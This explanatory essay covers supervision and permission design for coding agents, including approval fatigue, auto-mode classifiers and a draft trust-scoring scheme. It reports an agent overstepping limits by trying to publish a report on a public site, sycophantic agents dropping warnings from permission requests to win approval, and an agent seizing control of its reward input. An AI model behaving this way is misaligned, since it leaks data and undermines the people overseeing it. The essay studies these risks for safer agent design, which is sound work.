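Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts more emphasis on the freedom experienced users give the agent, observing that they don't intervene much more often than new users. Experienced users still leave about nine turns in ten uninterrupted, and the records can't show whether they were watching.

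The agent also stops itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, the most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

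Among other agents that use Anthropic's models, a person had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Both percentages are upper limits, because the model that classified the records sometimes labeled actions as involving a person when they did not.

The study records how much autonomy people gave agents, but doesn't show whether the agents deserved it. Some users may have turned on automatic approval because they disliked the default setting. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it before their 750th session, leaving more trusting users in the data. Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Among its own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions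 fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and the study doesn't compare how often actions went wrong with and without a person's approval.

### Does anyone read the requests?

If people approve requests without reading them, asking permission is a much weaker default than it seems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention after repeatedly clicking "approve". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show that people have stopped reading them. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do object when the question seems worth their attention.

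Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. At some point in each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The company gave the same commands to *auto mode*, in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so having both check every command would have raised the total to 943.

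Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers might have been more careful if they'd had their own code to protect. Its records of real use show a similar pattern but are harder to interpret, partly because the people who chose each mode may have been doing different work. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

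In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscriptions to Claude Code. In this mode, a classifier can block the agent's actions. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. By the end of a long session, the user may catch only one dangerous command in 20. The blocks may make people more alert, but the experiment didn't test this.

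Careful people can also approve requests without checking them closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who didn't. The sample was not representative, and the developers reported their own behavior.

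Part of the difficulty with permission requests is what people have to judge. A phone app that needs the camera requests access to one known thing. But as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) explains, a coding agent may ask to run a command that it chose partway through a task. The developer has to work out what the command would do and whether it belongs to the job they gave the agent.

### Earning authority from a record

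A designer can also base an agent's authority on its record instead of having it ask the user about every action. Sato (2026) proposes a detailed scheme for this in *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems*. The paper is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, and it has no standing as a standard. Its cover page says it may be cited only as "work in progress", and it expires in March 2027.

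The scheme gives each agent five scores between 0 and 1, all starting at 0.5. A control system checks the agent's actions against its permissions and keeps a signed record that the agent can't change. It calculates the scores from this record:

| Score | Rises when the agent | Falls when the agent | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | is confident and the system permits the action | is confident and the system refuses | 60 days |
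| Judgment | asks a person about a decision that needed one | asks about something trivial, or needs a person and gets no answer in time | 45 days |
| Effectiveness | reaches its goal | breaks a rule or has its authority withdrawn | 30 days |
| Precision | rarely has to undo its own steps | often has to undo them | 30 days |
| Adaptability | changes its approach after a refusal | keeps repeating the refused request | 45 days |

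The system may recommend giving the agent more authority only if all five scores have reached set thresholds, each score is based on at least 20 sessions, and none is declining. There must also have been no serious failure in the last 30 days. A person must then approve the increase. There are three levels of authority, and each increase raises the agent by one.

Without new evidence, the scores drift back towards 0.5, and their distance from it must shrink by at least half over each half-life. An effectiveness score of 0.9 would fall to 0.7 after 30 idle days and to 0.6 after 60. The draft contradicts itself about low scores. One rule forbids any score from rising without new evidence, while another raises scores below 0.5 back towards that value, which would let an agent improve a low score by doing nothing.

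Twenty sessions also provide little evidence about serious failures. An agent that causes serious trouble in one session out of ten has a 12% chance of completing 20 sessions without any. Good results on small jobs may also not carry over to large ones, just as a partner may cooperate only while the stakes are low. Sato recommends separate records for different kinds of work, but this helps here only if the designer also separates high-stakes work from low-stakes work.

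The judgment score can also penalize an agent for its reviewer's carelessness. By default, the scheme treats a question as trivial and lowers the score if a person approves the request in under 30 seconds. But a reviewer who clicks "approve" without reading will also answer that quickly, so an agent that was right to ask loses authority. Training the agent to raise its score would therefore teach it to ask less.

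The rules also reduce authority surprisingly slowly. The operator can make minor reductions automatic, but urgent ones always need a person's approval. One trigger for an urgent reduction is that the agent needed a person and nobody answered in time. That session ends, but the agent keeps its level of authority until somebody responds. A cautious scheme would reduce authority at once and have a person decide whether to restore it.

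### Which actions should still need a yes?

A designer who wants the agent to ask less often has to choose which actions still need permission. Each of the three common ways to choose lets some harmful actions through.

| The agent asks before | Example | Harm it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Certain types of task | Starting a large computation | An ordinary task with an unusual target |
| Actions it can't undo | Emailing a customer | Reading a secret, which changes nothing |
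| Actions with a large possible loss | Spending over a set limit | Many small losses that add up |

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computations, mainly uses the first. At its standard setting, the agent may edit files in the user's project folders without asking. It asks before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because writing there could alter the agent's own permissions. It also asks before submitting any computation, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

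Approval by type is easy to understand, but an action's type may be a poor guide to its danger. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Both actions were uploads, but auto mode blocked the second because its classifier also checks where the data is going. Users' own rules are often much broader. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything.

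Asking for approval only before irreversible actions fits the purpose better, since a person's attention is most valuable before a step that nobody can take back. It would also produce far fewer requests. In Anthropic's sample of almost a million actions by agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But whether the agent can undo an action may depend on the situation. Discarding changes to a file is permanent unless there is another copy, so the agent has to check for one first. Reading a password file leaves the file unchanged, but the agent can't unlearn the password, or take it back after passing it on.

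Limiting the size of the possible loss is the closest of the three rules to a risk budget. It works well for money if the limit covers the total as well as each payment. Otherwise, an agent that may spend up to 50 at a time can spend 5,000 in 100 payments. A designer can combine the three rules by forbidding some irreversible actions altogether, setting a total budget for actions with a price, and leaving the rest to approval by type. Many developers seem to want something similar. When Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers were requests for limits on what agents can do, ways to see what they are doing, or ways to undo it.

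### Learning what someone likes and what they allow

An agent that works with the same person for months can learn that they like short summaries or want tests written first. If it gets a preference wrong, the person corrects it. Permission is different because the person has to give it, even when the agent correctly predicts that they would.

Predicting that a person would approve an action is a poor way to tell whether the action is safe. Suppose a developer has approved an agent's last 200 requests, and the agent concludes that it may act without asking next time. The developer probably would have approved that request too. But the testers in Anthropic's experiment also approved 86% of the clearly dangerous commands, so the agent would often predict approval correctly even when the action was disastrous.

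An agent that learned its permissions from each person's habits would also have the most freedom with the people who check it least. Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that the autonomy that developers reported giving their agents varied much more from person to person than from one kind of work to another. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also approved more actions without a close look. Permissions learned from these habits would reflect the user's tolerance for risk more than the agent's reliability.

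Adapting to a user's taste can subtly weaken their supervision of the agent. Language models sometimes tell people what they want to hear, a fault researchers call *sycophancy*. If a user dislikes warnings, an agreeable agent may leave them out of its requests for permission, including the one that would have made the user refuse. An agent with memory can carry this habit into later projects, where the stakes may be higher. The risk is greatest if the designer rewards the agent for getting approvals, because it then benefits from any wording that makes approval more likely.

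Cohen and Hutter discuss a more extreme version of this problem. An agent whose operators type in its reward can't tell from experience whether the reward depends on satisfying them or only on which keys someone presses. An ordinary agent might experiment with taking over the keyboard. A sufficiently pessimistic one considers both possibilities, and if the reward depends on satisfying the operators, taking over the keyboard would earn it very little. They present this as an informal argument and don't claim to have settled the matter.

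Designers can keep preferences and permissions in separate records. The agent may update the preferences whenever it learns something, but only an explicit decision by the person can change the permissions, and the agent must have no way to edit them. The agent can adapt the length and tone of its requests for permission, as long as each request states what the action would change, who would see the result and whether anyone could undo it.

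### Why the earlier guarantees don't carry over

Several guarantees in earlier sections depend on conditions that software agents rarely meet. A maximin strategy or a certificate requires a complete list of what could happen, but a coding agent can write and run new programs, so nobody can list everything its next command might do. Cohen and Hutter's agent doesn't need the designer to list the bad outcomes, but in a realistic world it needs more computation than anyone can provide.

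A *sandbox*, an environment isolated from the rest of the system, restores part of the list by limiting what a command can access. It has a similar drawback to keeping a robot behind a fence. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new ability.

To use a ledger or a risk budget, the designer must be able to add up losses, but there is no agreed unit for deleted data, leaked secrets and wasted time. When Anthropic graded harm in real sessions, it used a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The scale ranks harms, but it doesn't show how many deleted rows are as bad as one leak, or how much useful work would make up for either.

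The statistical methods have a different problem, which is that they work only if future cases resemble past ones. If an agent has completed 200 independent sessions without serious trouble, its operator can be 95% confident that it causes such trouble in fewer than about 1.5% of sessions of that kind. But the company that provides the agent may replace its underlying model while keeping its name, settings and permissions. The figure then describes the old model. The new one may be better on average and still fail in situations the old one handled well.

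When a new model is released, users seem to give it roughly as much freedom as they gave the last one. The longest turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months, and Anthropic found that they grew smoothly across model releases. Anthropic takes this as a sign that trust and other factors mattered as well as the models' abilities. However, turn length is only a rough measure of autonomy, and the number of users was growing quickly at the same time.

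Sato's scheme would have the same difficulty, because it attaches the scores to the agent's registered identity rather than to a version of the model. An operator could register each new version as a new agent, with scores of 0.5 and no past sessions. But if the model changed every few weeks, an agent that worked once a day would then spend most of its time earning back its authority.
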